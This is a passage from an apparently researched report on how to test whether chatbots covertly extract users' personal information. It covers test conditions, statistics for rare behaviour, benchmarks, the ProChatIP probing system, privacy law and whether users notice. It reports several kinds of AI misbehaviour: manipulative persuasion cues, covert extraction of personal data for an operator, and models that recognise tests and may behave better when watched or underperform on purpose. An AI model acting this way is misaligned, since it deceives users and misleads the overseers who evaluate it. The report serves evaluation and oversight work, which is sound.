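The explicit instructions more than tripled the share of responses with cues, but the small differences in belief between the two chatbots could be due to chance. Results varied more in the other domains. In finance, 49% of the relevant participants strengthened their belief after talking to the explicitly instructed chatbot, compared with 42% for the chatbot given only a goal and 17% for the cards. In health, the chatbot given only a goal did worse than the cards, with 50% compared with 58%.

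Participants were less likely to move the chatbot's way in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it maligned a group or cast doubt on institutions. A chatbot may appeal to fear or guilt only after someone resists, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons, so these correlations don't show that such appeals backfire. The overall frequency of cues did not consistently predict success, which fits Shen and colleagues' results.

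The cue counts also depend on the accuracy of the model judge that produced them. On clear examples labelled by outside experts, the judge was 94.8% accurate, found 93.8% of the cues, and was correct in 92.8% of its detections. Its accuracy against human labels was only 57.3% on a harder set of responses, all of which an earlier version of the judge had flagged. Experts who labelled a few of these hard cases agreed slightly more with the judge (0.15 on a measure similar to kappa) than with lay raters (−0.046), but both scores are low. The judge's results are therefore better for comparing conditions with very different rates, such as 30.3% and 8.8%, than for establishing an exact rate.

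Akbulut and colleagues also had the model talk to simulated participants with different levels of expertise and resistance. Cues appeared in 64.5% of responses when the model had explicit instructions and 22.3% when it had only the covert goal. The researchers suggest that simulated participants converse differently from people. The researchers could also prompt the model more aggressively when no person would read the replies, which may have raised the rates further.

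The simulations included a condition that the human experiments lacked, in which the chatbot had no side to promote and only helped the participant decide. The judge flagged cues in 1.9% of the chatbot's responses in this condition. If the judge's scores on the clear examples were calculated on one pooled set, it wrongly flagged about 5% of the examples without a cue, so the 1.9% could all be false alarms.

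The study measured changes in belief and behaviour, not disclosure, so we can't use its percentages to estimate how much personal information a model would obtain. Its list of eight cues would also need replacing, because the study adviser used none of them. False promises and conformity pressure come closest to methods in the disclosure experiments, where one chatbot promised confidentiality and another mentioned what other people do. A disclosure test could still randomly assign people to different instructions and score the model's conduct separately from its effect. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) proposes a similar separation for persuasion and adds a measure of how well people detect it.

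### Four conditions for testing elicitation

In the manipulation study, a chatbot with a covert goal could still pursue it honestly by giving good arguments, so its use of manipulative cues was partly its own choice. A chatbot told to learn users' incomes without telling them why has no honest way to comply, because the misconduct is the task itself. Its compliance shows that it follows instructions, but not what it would do unprompted. A test of elicitation therefore needs two further conditions in which nobody has told the chatbot to seek anything.

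The table applies the design to the study adviser. Each system prompt keeps the contents of the one above it and adds one element.

| Condition | What the system prompt adds |
|---|---|
| No goal | A request to give study advice |
| Motive | The fact that the operator earns money by matching students with lenders |
| Covert goal | An instruction to find out users' incomes without revealing the purpose |
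| Covert goal with tactics | Suggestions for how to do it |

Attempts in the no-goal condition reveal a habit, perhaps learned from a training reward for learning about users. The increase from no goal to motive shows whether the model serves an interest nobody asked it to serve. The increase from motive to covert goal shows how far it obeys an improper instruction. The last increase shows how much an operator gains from knowing the techniques. If that gain is small, a platform that searched system prompts for lists of tactics would protect few users, because one sentence stating the goal would work nearly as well as a list.

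Suppose a test produced these results:

| Condition (invented figures) | Conversations with an attempt | Unnecessary true facts obtained per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No goal | 1% | 0.2 |
| Motive | 6% | 0.3 |
| Covert goal | 90% | 3.0 |
| Covert goal with tactics | 97% | 3.1 |

This model is highly capable of extracting personal information, and an operator needs no expertise to use that capability. The model also has a modest tendency to act on a commercial motive, which would not show up in a test that used only the last two conditions. These are separate problems for the developer, because training the model to refuse covert goals might not reduce the 6%.

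Evaluators also use the no-goal condition as the honest chatbot when they subtract what users would have disclosed anyway. This subtraction measures the effect of an instruction, but it can hide a tendency the model has without one. If a model asks every user about money whatever its prompt contains, the subtraction removes those disclosures from the result. Evaluators should therefore report the no-goal attempts separately, using the necessity test to decide which questions count.

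The motive condition needs the most care. A model might ask more questions merely because its prompt is longer or mentions business, so some conversations should use a prompt with an irrelevant commercial fact, such as where the operator has its offices. A model might also take the remark about lenders as a hint to collect information. The condition is partly meant to test this, but the result will depend on the wording. Evaluators can try a range of wordings, from a passing mention of lenders to something close to a request, and report where in that range the model starts trying to elicit information. They should count separately any question that openly explains the lenders' interest.

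### When attempts are rare

An honest model may make attempts so seldom that a test finds none. If the true share of conversations with an attempt is $p$, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no attempts in $n$ conversations is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With 300 conversations and a $p$ of 1%, the chance of seeing no attempts is about 5%. Evaluators who find no attempts in 300 conversations can rule out rates above about 1% at the usual 95% level of confidence, but not lower rates. A rate of 1% would mean 10,000 conversations with an attempt in every million. In general, if $n$ trials produce no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, so evaluators would need about 30,000 conversations with no attempts to rule out a rate of one in 10,000.

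The 1% is an upper limit, not a best guess. A common way to estimate the rate, used in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), is to add half a case to the count and one to the number of trials. For zero cases in 300 conversations, that gives $0.5/301$, or about 0.17%.

Errors by the model judge add uncertainty. If the judge catches only half the conversations with attempts, the true rate could be 2% even when it flags none of 300. If it wrongly flags 1.7% of conversations without attempts, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in the rental-scam test, it will flag about five of 300 even when none contain an attempt, so people have to read what it flags. The UK AI Security Institute had to do this in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models would sabotage research. A model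 judge flagged some conversations, but every one the researchers reviewed by hand was a false alarm.

The formula also assumes that attempts are equally likely in every conversation, but they may depend on what the user says first. Suppose that one opening message in a thousand, such as a remark about debt, always makes the chatbot start probing, and that the others never do. A test of 300 conversations would miss the problem 74% of the time if every opening were different, and 97% of the time if it used 30 openings ten times each. Evaluators should therefore try new openings before repeating any.

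Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, offer a way to use repetition well. They estimate the probability that each message produces the unwanted behaviour, even when a single reply would look harmless, and extend the trend among the ten highest probabilities to a larger number of messages. When they forecast misuse risks for 90,000 messages from 900, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. They also calculate the chance of at least one bad reply,

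$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability for message $i$. At one in 100,000 for every message, a million messages would almost certainly produce at least one. That figure matters for behaviour where a single case could be catastrophic. For intrusive questions, the expected number of cases and who receives them are more useful.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can also test a new model on conversations that people have already had. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who allow the company to use their data to improve its models, and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a user message, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They later compared their predictions with how the newer model behaved in actual use.

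OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. The predicted rate of misusing a browser as a calculator was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. OpenAI warns that the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Outsiders can apply the method to public collections of chats, but the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44 with 100,000 conversations from one collection, WildChat.

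The published examples did not include elicitation, but the method would suit the no-goal condition because real people with real tasks wrote the messages. It would catch an unnecessary question about income more easily than it would catch the study adviser's slow approach, because it tests one reply at a time and the user in an old conversation can't answer a new question. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns, but they were not measuring a behaviour that consists of steering a conversation. They also left out traffic from businesses that build their own products on the models, so their results are limited evidence about chatbots with an operator's instructions.

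### From attempts to expected harm

A frequent but clumsy chatbot can do more damage than a rare but skilful one. A simple estimate of the expected harm is

$$H = N \times a \times s \times h,$$

where $N$ is the number of conversations, $a$ the share with an attempt, $s$ the chance that such a conversation yields a fact the user would not otherwise have given, and $h$ the average harm from that fact. Suppose two models each have a million conversations. The first makes attempts in 0.1% of them and succeeds in 60% of those, which yields 600 facts. The second makes attempts in 5% and succeeds in only 4% of those, but obtains 2,000.

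For misuse by operators, $a$ is close to one and $N$ is the number of conversations that people have with malicious chatbots. No test of the model can measure $N$, because $N$ depends on how many operators want to misuse the model and how many users they attract. A capability test can show only how bad each conversation would be.

Multiplying $a$ by $s$ is not valid if they were measured under different conditions. The success rate of a model that was given a covert goal and tactics applies to planned extraction, and the model's unprompted questions may succeed much more or much less often. Evaluators should measure success on the same kind of attempt that they counted. If there are too few unprompted attempts to do this, they could insert typical examples into other conversations and see how people respond.

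It also goes wrong when a chatbot makes more attempts with the users who are most likely to answer. Suppose half the users are open and half are guarded. The chatbot makes attempts with 10% of the open users and none of the guarded ones, so $a$ is 5%. If evaluators tried the same questions on everyone, 80% of open users and 10% of guarded users would answer, so $s$ would be 45%. Multiplying gives a success in 2.25% of conversations, but the true figure is 4%, because every attempt went to someone open. In general,

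$$\text{average of } as = \bar a\,\bar s + \text{Cov}(a,s),$$

where the last term, the covariance, is positive when attempts and success rise together. Evaluators can avoid the error by estimating $a$ and $s$ for each group of users and adding up the results.

Harm doesn't always rise in proportion to the number of facts either, because facts that seem harmless on their own can identify someone when combined. A single average also doesn't show whether everyone is harmed a little or people in debt are harmed a lot. Finally, the product is zero whenever every attempt fails, although Akbulut and colleagues would still count the attempts as a harm. It is therefore best to publish $a$ and $s$ alongside any estimate of $H$.

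### Refusals that hide capability

A model that refuses a covert goal may look incapable of pursuing it. In the London and Valencia trial, a test that stopped at the models' first refusals would have recorded no capability.

Evaluators can separate capability from tendency by reporting how often a model refuses and how much it extracts when it doesn't. A model that refuses in 80% of conversations and obtains five facts in each of the others averages one fact per conversation, the same as a model that never refuses and always obtains one. But an operator who got around the refusals could obtain five facts per conversation with the first model and only one with the second. Developers can measure this capability directly by testing a version of the model that they haven't trained to refuse.

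Outside evaluators seldom have such a version, so they have to reword the instruction instead, and may find a wording that works for one model but not another. Anthropic's alignment researchers acknowledge that differences between models in their own audits may partly reflect a failure to find the set-up that would draw the behaviour out of each. Evaluators should at least put the same effort into every model and report how much that was. A refusal is still a good sign about the model's conduct, and it belongs in the propensity results because it shows what happens when an ordinary operator asks once.

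### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models a mix of 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. The researchers treat these scores as an upper bound, because a model that can't tell the difference when asked is unlikely to notice it unprompted.

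A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a report from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites UK AI Security Institute results for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its suspicion in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. Evaluators who search replies for remarks such as "this looks like a test" will therefore miss most cases in which the model recognises one.

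Researchers disagree about how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test refused more often and scored better on safety. It also cites experiments in which changing a model's internal signals about being tested changed its compliance with harmful requests. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. These findings may be compatible, since a model can act on a suspicion without mentioning it, or mention it without changing its behaviour. According to the same paper, one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment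 because the model seemed to recognise the test.

If a model recognizes a propensity test, it might behave better than usual because it is being watched, or worse because no real person would be harmed. If it recognizes a capability test, it might underperform on purpose. Recognition could also distort the comparison between the four conditions, because some look more like tests than others. A student asking about a statistics exam looks ordinary, but an order to collect incomes in secret looks like something an evaluator would write.

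The UK AI Security Institute's work suggests that the task itself can reveal to a model that it is being tested. Souly and colleagues built a realistic imitation of a coding assistant and had models compare its transcripts with real ones. When both involved ordinary tasks, most models did worse than chance at picking out the imitation, and the best was right 62% of the time. Models recognised the imitation more easily when it contained an opportunity for sabotage. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly found that awareness depended on how plausible the task was rather than how realistic the scenario was. More convincing simulated students would therefore help mainly in the no-goal and motive conditions.

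Replaying real conversations largely removes the clues that a conversation is a test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all of the traditional test cases. Where evaluators can't use real conversations, they can ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test and report the answers for each condition. If the model is equally likely to class the no-goal and motive conditions as tests, then test recognition is a less likely explanation for a difference in its behavior between them.

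Even a realistic test can't rule out that a model misbehaves only when it is confident it won't be caught, or only after some trigger. Souly and colleagues give this caveat about their own finding of no sabotage. A habit left over from training is easier to find because the model isn't trying to hide it.

### Prompts that create the behaviour, and results that don't travel

Evaluators can also produce the behaviour they are looking for. Souly and colleagues used a language model to run their tests and told it to try to find misconduct. When given a harmless task about improving a model's mathematics, it sometimes changed the task to teaching models to solve pupils' homework rather than offer teaching advice. The tested models sometimes refused the changed task. The researchers also ran a separate set of tests without the instruction to find misconduct.

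An elicitation test could go wrong in the same way. If the simulated student's instructions tell her to keep mentioning money worries, a chatbot that asks about her budget may only be responding to what she brought up. Someone who doesn't know which behaviour is being tested could write the simulated users' instructions, and evaluators could check how often real students raise the same subjects. The operator's prompt needs a similar check because, as Anthropic's researchers argue, how much a finding should change our view of the risk depends on whether a similar set-up could plausibly arise in real use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), which studied a different rare failure, found that its estimates varied substantially with the collection of prompts. Evaluators should therefore use several collections and publish the range of estimates.

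Results from one country may not hold in another, either. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, 22 of 24 comparisons of India with the UK or the US showed a significant difference, while most comparisons between the UK and the US did not. Participants in India were more likely to commit money or support in the health and policy experiments, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. The researchers pooled the conditions for these comparisons, so some of the gap may reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or spend a bonus, whatever the chatbot does. To find out whether a chatbot has more effect in one country, evaluators have to compare the chatbot with the control condition within each country, then compare those differences across countries.

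Elicitation results could vary by language and country because both users and the model may behave differently. A question about family or salary that seems intrusive in one country may be ordinary politeness in another, which affects whether users answer and whether they would object. The model may refuse a covert goal in English but accept it in Hindi. None of the disclosure experiments described here ran the same chatbot in two languages. Evaluators can run all four conditions with simulated users in each language the chatbot will support, but they need local participants to measure disclosure.

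## Do chatbots in general use seek personal information, and what rules bind them?

Honest operators don't tell their chatbots to secretly collect personal information, so these chatbots work under something like the no-goal or motive condition. There is little evidence on how often these chatbots ask for facts they don't need, and much of it comes from tests designed for other purposes.

### Chatbots with no instruction to extract

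The closest thing to a measurement with real people comes from the benign chatbots in the London and Valencia trial, which rarely asked for personal data in 84.9% of conversations and asked more often in the other 20 or so. Some of those requests were probably legitimate, since advice on changing careers depends on the person's current job. Zhan and colleagues also used older models, which are a poor guide to current ones.

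*Towards Proactive Information Probing* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often chatbots could obtain a chosen fact from simulated customers. An ordinary customer-service chatbot, included for comparison, never did, but it had no instruction to look for the fact, which was typically an obscure financial figure. The result shows that chatbots don't obtain such figures by accident, but leaves open whether they ask for other personal information, such as where a customer lives.

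The evidence is better for phone-use agents, models that operate a phone's screen on the user's behalf, for example to book an appointment. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?*, built ten imitation apps that recorded everything an agent typed, even in forms it never submitted. Each agent could use some of the user's details freely but had to ask permission for others, such as an ID number. The apps tested in three ways whether the agent would request or enter details it didn't need. An optional box for an insurance number might follow a required box for the insurer's name, to see whether the agent would ask for the number. A "Priority Scheduling" box might ask again for a phone number the agent had already entered. An optional date of birth might sit between two required entries.

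The researchers scored each run from 0 to 1 on the temptations the agent had reached, and set 0.7 as the passing mark. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Tasks completed | Tasks completed with a passing privacy score | Completed tasks that failed on privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.8% | 47.2% | 43% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 76.0% | 47.6% | 37% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.2% | 45.2% | 31% |
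| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 57.2% | 31.2% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.4% | 22.0% | 56% |

Nobody had told these agents to collect anything. All five did worst at leaving optional fields blank, which Tang and colleagues attribute to a tendency to complete the task. A study adviser with the same tendency might ask the nursing student for her employer's name only because its study plan template has a space for it.

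The agent asked the user for information only through permission requests, which it had to make openly and with a reason. The experiment therefore provides evidence that models fail the necessity test without being told to, but no evidence about concealment. Because the simulated user granted every request, we can't tell whether an agent would have accepted a refusal or tried again.

### What the manipulation benchmarks cover

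Several benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests run on many models, measure manipulation by chatbots, and a measure of covert elicitation would fit among them. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests for "dark patterns", designs that lead people to act against their own intentions. Its six categories are favouring the developer's products, befriending users to keep them, flattering their opinions, posing as a person, producing harmful content, and quietly changing the meaning of a text the user wanted summarised or reworded. *DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues) adds four more, including exploiting a user's admitted ignorance and evading awkward questions.

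Two other benchmarks use longer conversations. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores models on 15 manipulative strategies, from inventing facts to emotional blackmail. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* covers a much wider range of good and bad behaviour, including on privacy.

| Benchmark | Material | Measure of data-seeking |
|---|---|---|
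| DarkBench | 660 prompts, one reply to each | None |
| DarkBench+ | 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English | None among its ten main categories |
| CogManip | 1,000 scenarios of four turns each | None |
| ImpactBench | 809 behaviours, 48,540 simulated conversations | A combined score for privacy and security |

On privacy and security, the ten models in ImpactBench showed the desirable behaviour in 80.6% of tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 72.8%. They did better here than in most areas; overall, they avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of tests. But a combined score can't show whether a model failed by asking for facts it didn't need or in some other way. The 27.2% failure rate is also a poor guide to ordinary use, because the model playing the user has instructions to provoke failures, according to the benchmark's technical guide, MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact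 on Humans*.

Anyone can propose a new behaviour for ImpactBench, so researchers could add one for unnecessary personal questions. But ImpactBench tests each behaviour in only six conversations per model. Even if a model passed all six, its true failure rate in such conversations could be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level, so measuring rare attempts to elicit personal information would require far more conversations.

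CogManip would be hard to adapt for a different reason. It gave every model a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, so it never tested a model without instructions. In an extra experiment, it told two models to respect the user's autonomy. DeepSeek-V3.2's score for encouraging dependence fell by 1.41 points on a ten-point scale, while GPT-5.4's influence on the simulated user hardly changed. This experiment isn't a neutral baseline either, because it instructed the models to behave well.

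The scoring is also too sensitive for measuring elicitation. Yue and colleagues told their model judge to count even one superfluous sympathetic sentence as manipulation if the tested model planned it, and to be reluctant to give a zero. By that rule, almost any friendly chatbot that asks a question would seem to be extracting information. After adjustment for each person's scoring habits, the judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.459. The two sets of scores therefore share only about a fifth of their variation, though the researchers call the correlation strong evidence of consistency.

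The benchmarks do show that models readily act as a user's friend. In DarkBench, models tried to build a friendship in 77% of replies to prompts that invited it, such as a user asking whether the chatbot could talk every day. Liu and colleagues found rates of 72.4% in Chinese and 75.2% in English across nearly 40 models. In ImpactBench's emotional conversations, models avoided encouraging the user to keep talking only 1.7% of the time. People confide more in those they like, so a chatbot that behaves this way may receive a lot of personal information without seeking any. A test that counted only attempts to elicit information would miss these disclosures.

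### What developers report

Developers publish system cards, which describe the safety tests they ran on a model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers disallowed content, simulated conversations about mental health, and attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Anthropic tested whether a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 trained to help with anything could run influence campaigns. That version scored in the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation, but the company called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

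None of these evaluates whether a model asks users for personal facts it doesn't need. The closest result is in the summary of the Claude Sonnet 5 card, where Anthropic reports that the model was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. A malicious operator would use such a prompt, but the overall result doesn't show whether the model became more willing to secretly collect information about users' incomes.

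Anthropic already runs an automated audit of its models' behaviour. Without much extra work, it could add a specific count of unnecessary personal questions in conversations where nobody told the model to ask them.

### Why a business might want the answers

Chat transcripts are valuable to developers as training data. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had in force in May 2025. All six appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, and some gave users no way to opt out. The training data could include health information and uploaded files, and four of the companies appeared to include children's chats. Some companies kept chats indefinitely.

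The policies are also hard to follow. OpenAI's rules on chat data were spread over at least six documents. Someone who read all of them would learn what the company might do with an answer, but privacy policies don't cover which questions the chatbot will ask or why.

King and colleagues argue that the demand for data gives developers a reason to collect as much as they can from their own customers, contrary to data minimisation. This incentive can have an effect even if nobody instructs a chatbot to pry. For example, a team that compares two versions of a chatbot and keeps the one whose conversations make better training data may end up with the one that asks more about people's lives.

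Advertising would give companies a more direct motive to seek personal information, because advertisers pay more to reach people whose age, income and plans they know. Kran and colleagues based their categories mainly on the incentives of companies that sell subscriptions, and they warn that other kinds of business may produce other dark patterns. Evaluators could test for this with a version of the motive condition that mentions advertising instead of lenders. A company with other large services may have less need to ask users for information. Google and Meta, for example, say they may use what they know from their other services to personalise a chatbot's replies.

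### A chatbot trained to probe

Huang and colleagues set out to make customer-service chatbots collect information for the company. In their example, a customer asks about the price of iron ore. The chatbot answers, remarks that the customer seems to follow the market, and asks whether they have been watching inventory levels. The customer replies that there is a serious backlog, information the company can use to set its prices.

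Their system, ProChatIP, adds a small model that decides at each turn whether the chatbot should ask for the target fact or just answer the customer. A larger model then writes the reply. The researchers first trained the small model on 600 invented conversations showing good and bad moments to ask. They then improved it by reinforcement learning with simulated customers, using these rewards:

| Decision | Circumstances | Reward |
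|---|---|---|
| Ask | The customer gives the target fact | Large reward |
| Ask | The customer refuses or is annoyed | Penalty |
| Ask | The customer ignores the question | Small penalty |
| Wait | The customer has just refused | Large reward |
| Wait | The customer has just ignored a question | Small reward |
| Wait | The chatbot also waited last time | Heavy penalty |

If $R_t$ is the reward at turn $t$, training maximises the expected value of

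$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}R_t,$$

where $T$ is the number of turns and $\gamma$ again discounts later rewards. The chatbot therefore gains by getting the fact early, backing off after a refusal, and never giving up for long.

With GPT-4o mini writing the replies, ProChatIP obtained the target fact in 87.4% of conversations, compared with 85.8% for the best rival that also had instructions to probe. With the smaller Qwen3 8B, the figures were 74.1% and 61.3%. The 11.36% improvement reported in the paper averages relative gains of about 2% with GPT-4o mini and 21% with Qwen3 8B, so the more capable model needed little help to get the answer.

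The training made more difference to how customers reacted. With GPT-4o mini, customers refused or ignored 24.6% of ProChatIP's questions, compared with 50.3% of the rival's, and its conversations were more than a third shorter. On one of the two sets of questions, a version trained only by reinforcement learning obtained the fact almost as often as the full system (80.9% against 81.3%), but customers rejected 64% of its questions, compared with 35% of the full system's.

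In the human test, only six people played customers, using supplied queries. They had five conversations with each system and decided for themselves whether to answer. ProChatIP again performed best. But the researchers compared it only with other chatbots that probed, so we can't tell from this test whether people would have preferred one that didn't. Participants also didn't risk their own privacy by answering, because the facts came from financial documents.

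This kind of training selects for questions that people don't mind at the time they are asked. The objection test is about whether they would mind if they knew the purpose, which the reward doesn't measure. If a customer answers cheerfully, that counts as a success even if she would be angry to learn that the company was collecting her answers. Huang and colleagues never rewarded concealment, and the part they trained controls only the timing of questions. They suggest that later systems should also learn better wording and how to steer a conversation gradually towards the target. A system rewarded in the same way for wording could learn to hide its purpose because people refuse less often when the purpose is hidden.

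The researchers strongly condemn using the method to collect private data and call for models that refuse such tasks, but their own system has no such safeguard. It takes the target fact as an input, and the rewards would be the same if that fact were a customer's salary.

### Auditing the products themselves

A finding about a model may not hold for a product built on it, because, as MIT Media Lab warns, prompts, memory and safeguards can all change a model's behaviour. Kran and colleagues could not systematically test commercial chatbots because the products' system prompts are private. Privacy policies don't fill this gap, since they wouldn't show what a companion chatbot asks its users. King and colleagues' review of policies also covered six large developers but left out Character.ai, a well-known companion service.

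Auditors could open accounts under invented identities and hold the same conversations with many products. With companion apps, where almost any personal question can seem relevant, they would do best to focus on questions about facts that friends rarely need to know, such as an employer's name or the size of someone's savings. They could also mention a fact in one conversation and check later whether the app lets the user see that the fact has been stored.

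Stores of custom chatbots are harder to audit because of their size. If auditors tested 1,000 chatbots chosen at random from a store of three million and found none that sought personal information, the true share that do could still be about 0.3%, or 9,000 chatbots. A random sample would also consist mostly of chatbots that hardly anyone uses, so auditors should test the most popular ones separately.

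### What the law would require a test to show

The GDPR doesn't require proof of harm. To show that an operator collected more than it needed, an investigator would need the operator's stated purpose as well as the transcripts. The investigator could then use the removal test to check whether the service worked as well without the fact. Article 5 also requires organisations to treat people fairly and openly, and Article 13 requires them to explain their purposes when they collect the data, so the investigator would also need the privacy notice and a record of what the user saw. A regulator can demand the system prompt and logs, which outside evaluators rarely have. Questions the user didn't answer are weaker evidence, because they collected no new data.

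The EU's AI Act sets a much higher threshold for prohibiting manipulation. Kran and colleagues describe it as prohibiting manipulative techniques that impair people's autonomy, but they leave out the threshold of harm. Under Article 5, the system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must also take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

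An elicitation test could supply most of this evidence. The system prompt might show a deceptive technique, and a comparison with an honest chatbot would show whether people disclosed what they would otherwise have withheld. Significant harm is harder to establish. Few people would call losing control of facts such as their age and hobbies significant harm. A bank password obtained for fraud would be a much stronger case. For anything in between, investigators would have to learn where the information went and what the recipient could do with it.

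The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Commission uses it to hold companies to what they tell consumers. To prove deception, the Commission would need to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable user about something that mattered to their choice. If a chatbot promised confidentiality and the company then sold the conversation, a transcript and a record of the sale would be strong evidence of deception. A claim of unfairness would require substantial injury that users couldn't reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighed.

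King and colleagues report that the Commission had made three companies delete personal data they had used to train AI systems, along with the resulting algorithms. When they wrote, it had taken no such action against a large developer of language models. California's privacy law requires companies to list the categories of personal information they collected over the previous year. Auditors could compare that list with what a chatbot asks for in transcripts and investigate any category missing from the list.

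### What the developers' own rules require

Anthropic's constitution for Claude allows operators to restrict what Claude does for users but not to make it work against them. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help with unauthorised data collection, whatever the operator's instructions. The covert-goal condition tests this almost directly, because each conversation in which Claude agrees to secretly find out a user's income is evidence of a breach. An evaluator would still have to show that the collection was unauthorised, and a system prompt that told Claude to hide the purpose from users would be strong evidence of that.

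OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, commits it to "safeguarding individuals' privacy in their interactions with AI" and to not allowing its models to be used for targeted or scaled manipulation. One transcript could show that a chatbot manipulated a user, but showing scale would require the operator's logs or many test conversations. OpenAI also promises to be open about the important rules behind its models' behaviour, but only in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. That promise wouldn't cover a student using another company's study adviser, even if the adviser ran on an OpenAI model.

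Developers enforce these rules by training their models and by cutting off operators who break the rules. Neither method works against someone who runs a downloaded model privately. Such an operator could still be breaking the law, but a regulator would have to find the chatbot before it could act.

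## How reliably do users notice?

When an operator runs a downloaded model privately, its users may be the only people who could catch it collecting personal information. Researchers have found it hard to measure how often users would notice, partly because asking people what they noticed can suggest to them that there was something to notice.

### Ways of measuring noticing

Favourable ratings of a chatbot are poor evidence that users missed its manipulation, because a satisfied user may have noticed and not minded. Zhang and colleagues relied on such ratings. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral. In 18.4% of the cases where people recognised the manipulation, they still preferred the manipulative reply. Low ratings don't show that users noticed manipulation either, since they may simply reflect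 bad advice.

Asking users directly can lead them to over-report. A question such as "Did the chatbot try to get personal information out of you?" raises a possibility that many users had not considered, and some will say yes because it now seems plausible. People also misremember what they saw. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which 509 people talked to a chatbot with no label identifying it as AI. Afterwards, 150 of them (29.5%) said they had seen such a label. In another group, which saw a notice about the chatbot's persuasive intent, about a fifth failed to recall it correctly.

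An open question, such as "What do you think the chatbot was trying to do?", reveals less about the purpose of the test than a direct one. It probably undercounts the users who noticed something, since someone with a vague suspicion may not think it worth mentioning. One person who tried an early version of the warning system built by Smith and colleagues described "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". Evaluators should therefore ask the open question first, because they can't undo the effect of the direct one. Anyone who then answers yes to the direct question should have to name the facts the chatbot was trying to obtain, which is hard to do from suspicion alone.

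Evaluators can also give users a button for flagging suspicious messages during the conversation. This records when a user noticed, which questionnaires can't do reliably. However, users who see the button learn that there may be manipulation to report, and people who are busy with a task may not bother to use it.

These methods measure different things. A flag shows that the user noticed the chatbot seeking something, and her answer to the open question shows whether she worked out why. To learn whether she knows how much she revealed, evaluators need to ask her to estimate it, as in the Scharff experiments, where sources often underestimated how much they had revealed. A user might flag a question about her wages without realizing that she has also revealed her home town.

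### Separating detection from suspicion

None of these measures means much without a comparison to an honest chatbot with the same public task. Suppose that 40% of users flag a chatbot that covertly extracts personal information, and 30% flag the honest one. The covert extraction then raised the flag rate by only 10 percentage points.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, offers a way to deal with this. It assumes that every conversation leaves a user with some degree of suspicion, and that she flags the chatbot if her suspicion passes a threshold. The hit rate $H$ is the share of users who flag the extracting chatbot, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share who flag the honest one. Sensitivity, called d-prime, is

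$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A $d'$ of 0 means that users can't tell the two chatbots apart at all. In the example,

$$d' = z(0.40) - z(0.30) = -0.25 - (-0.52) \approx 0.27.$$

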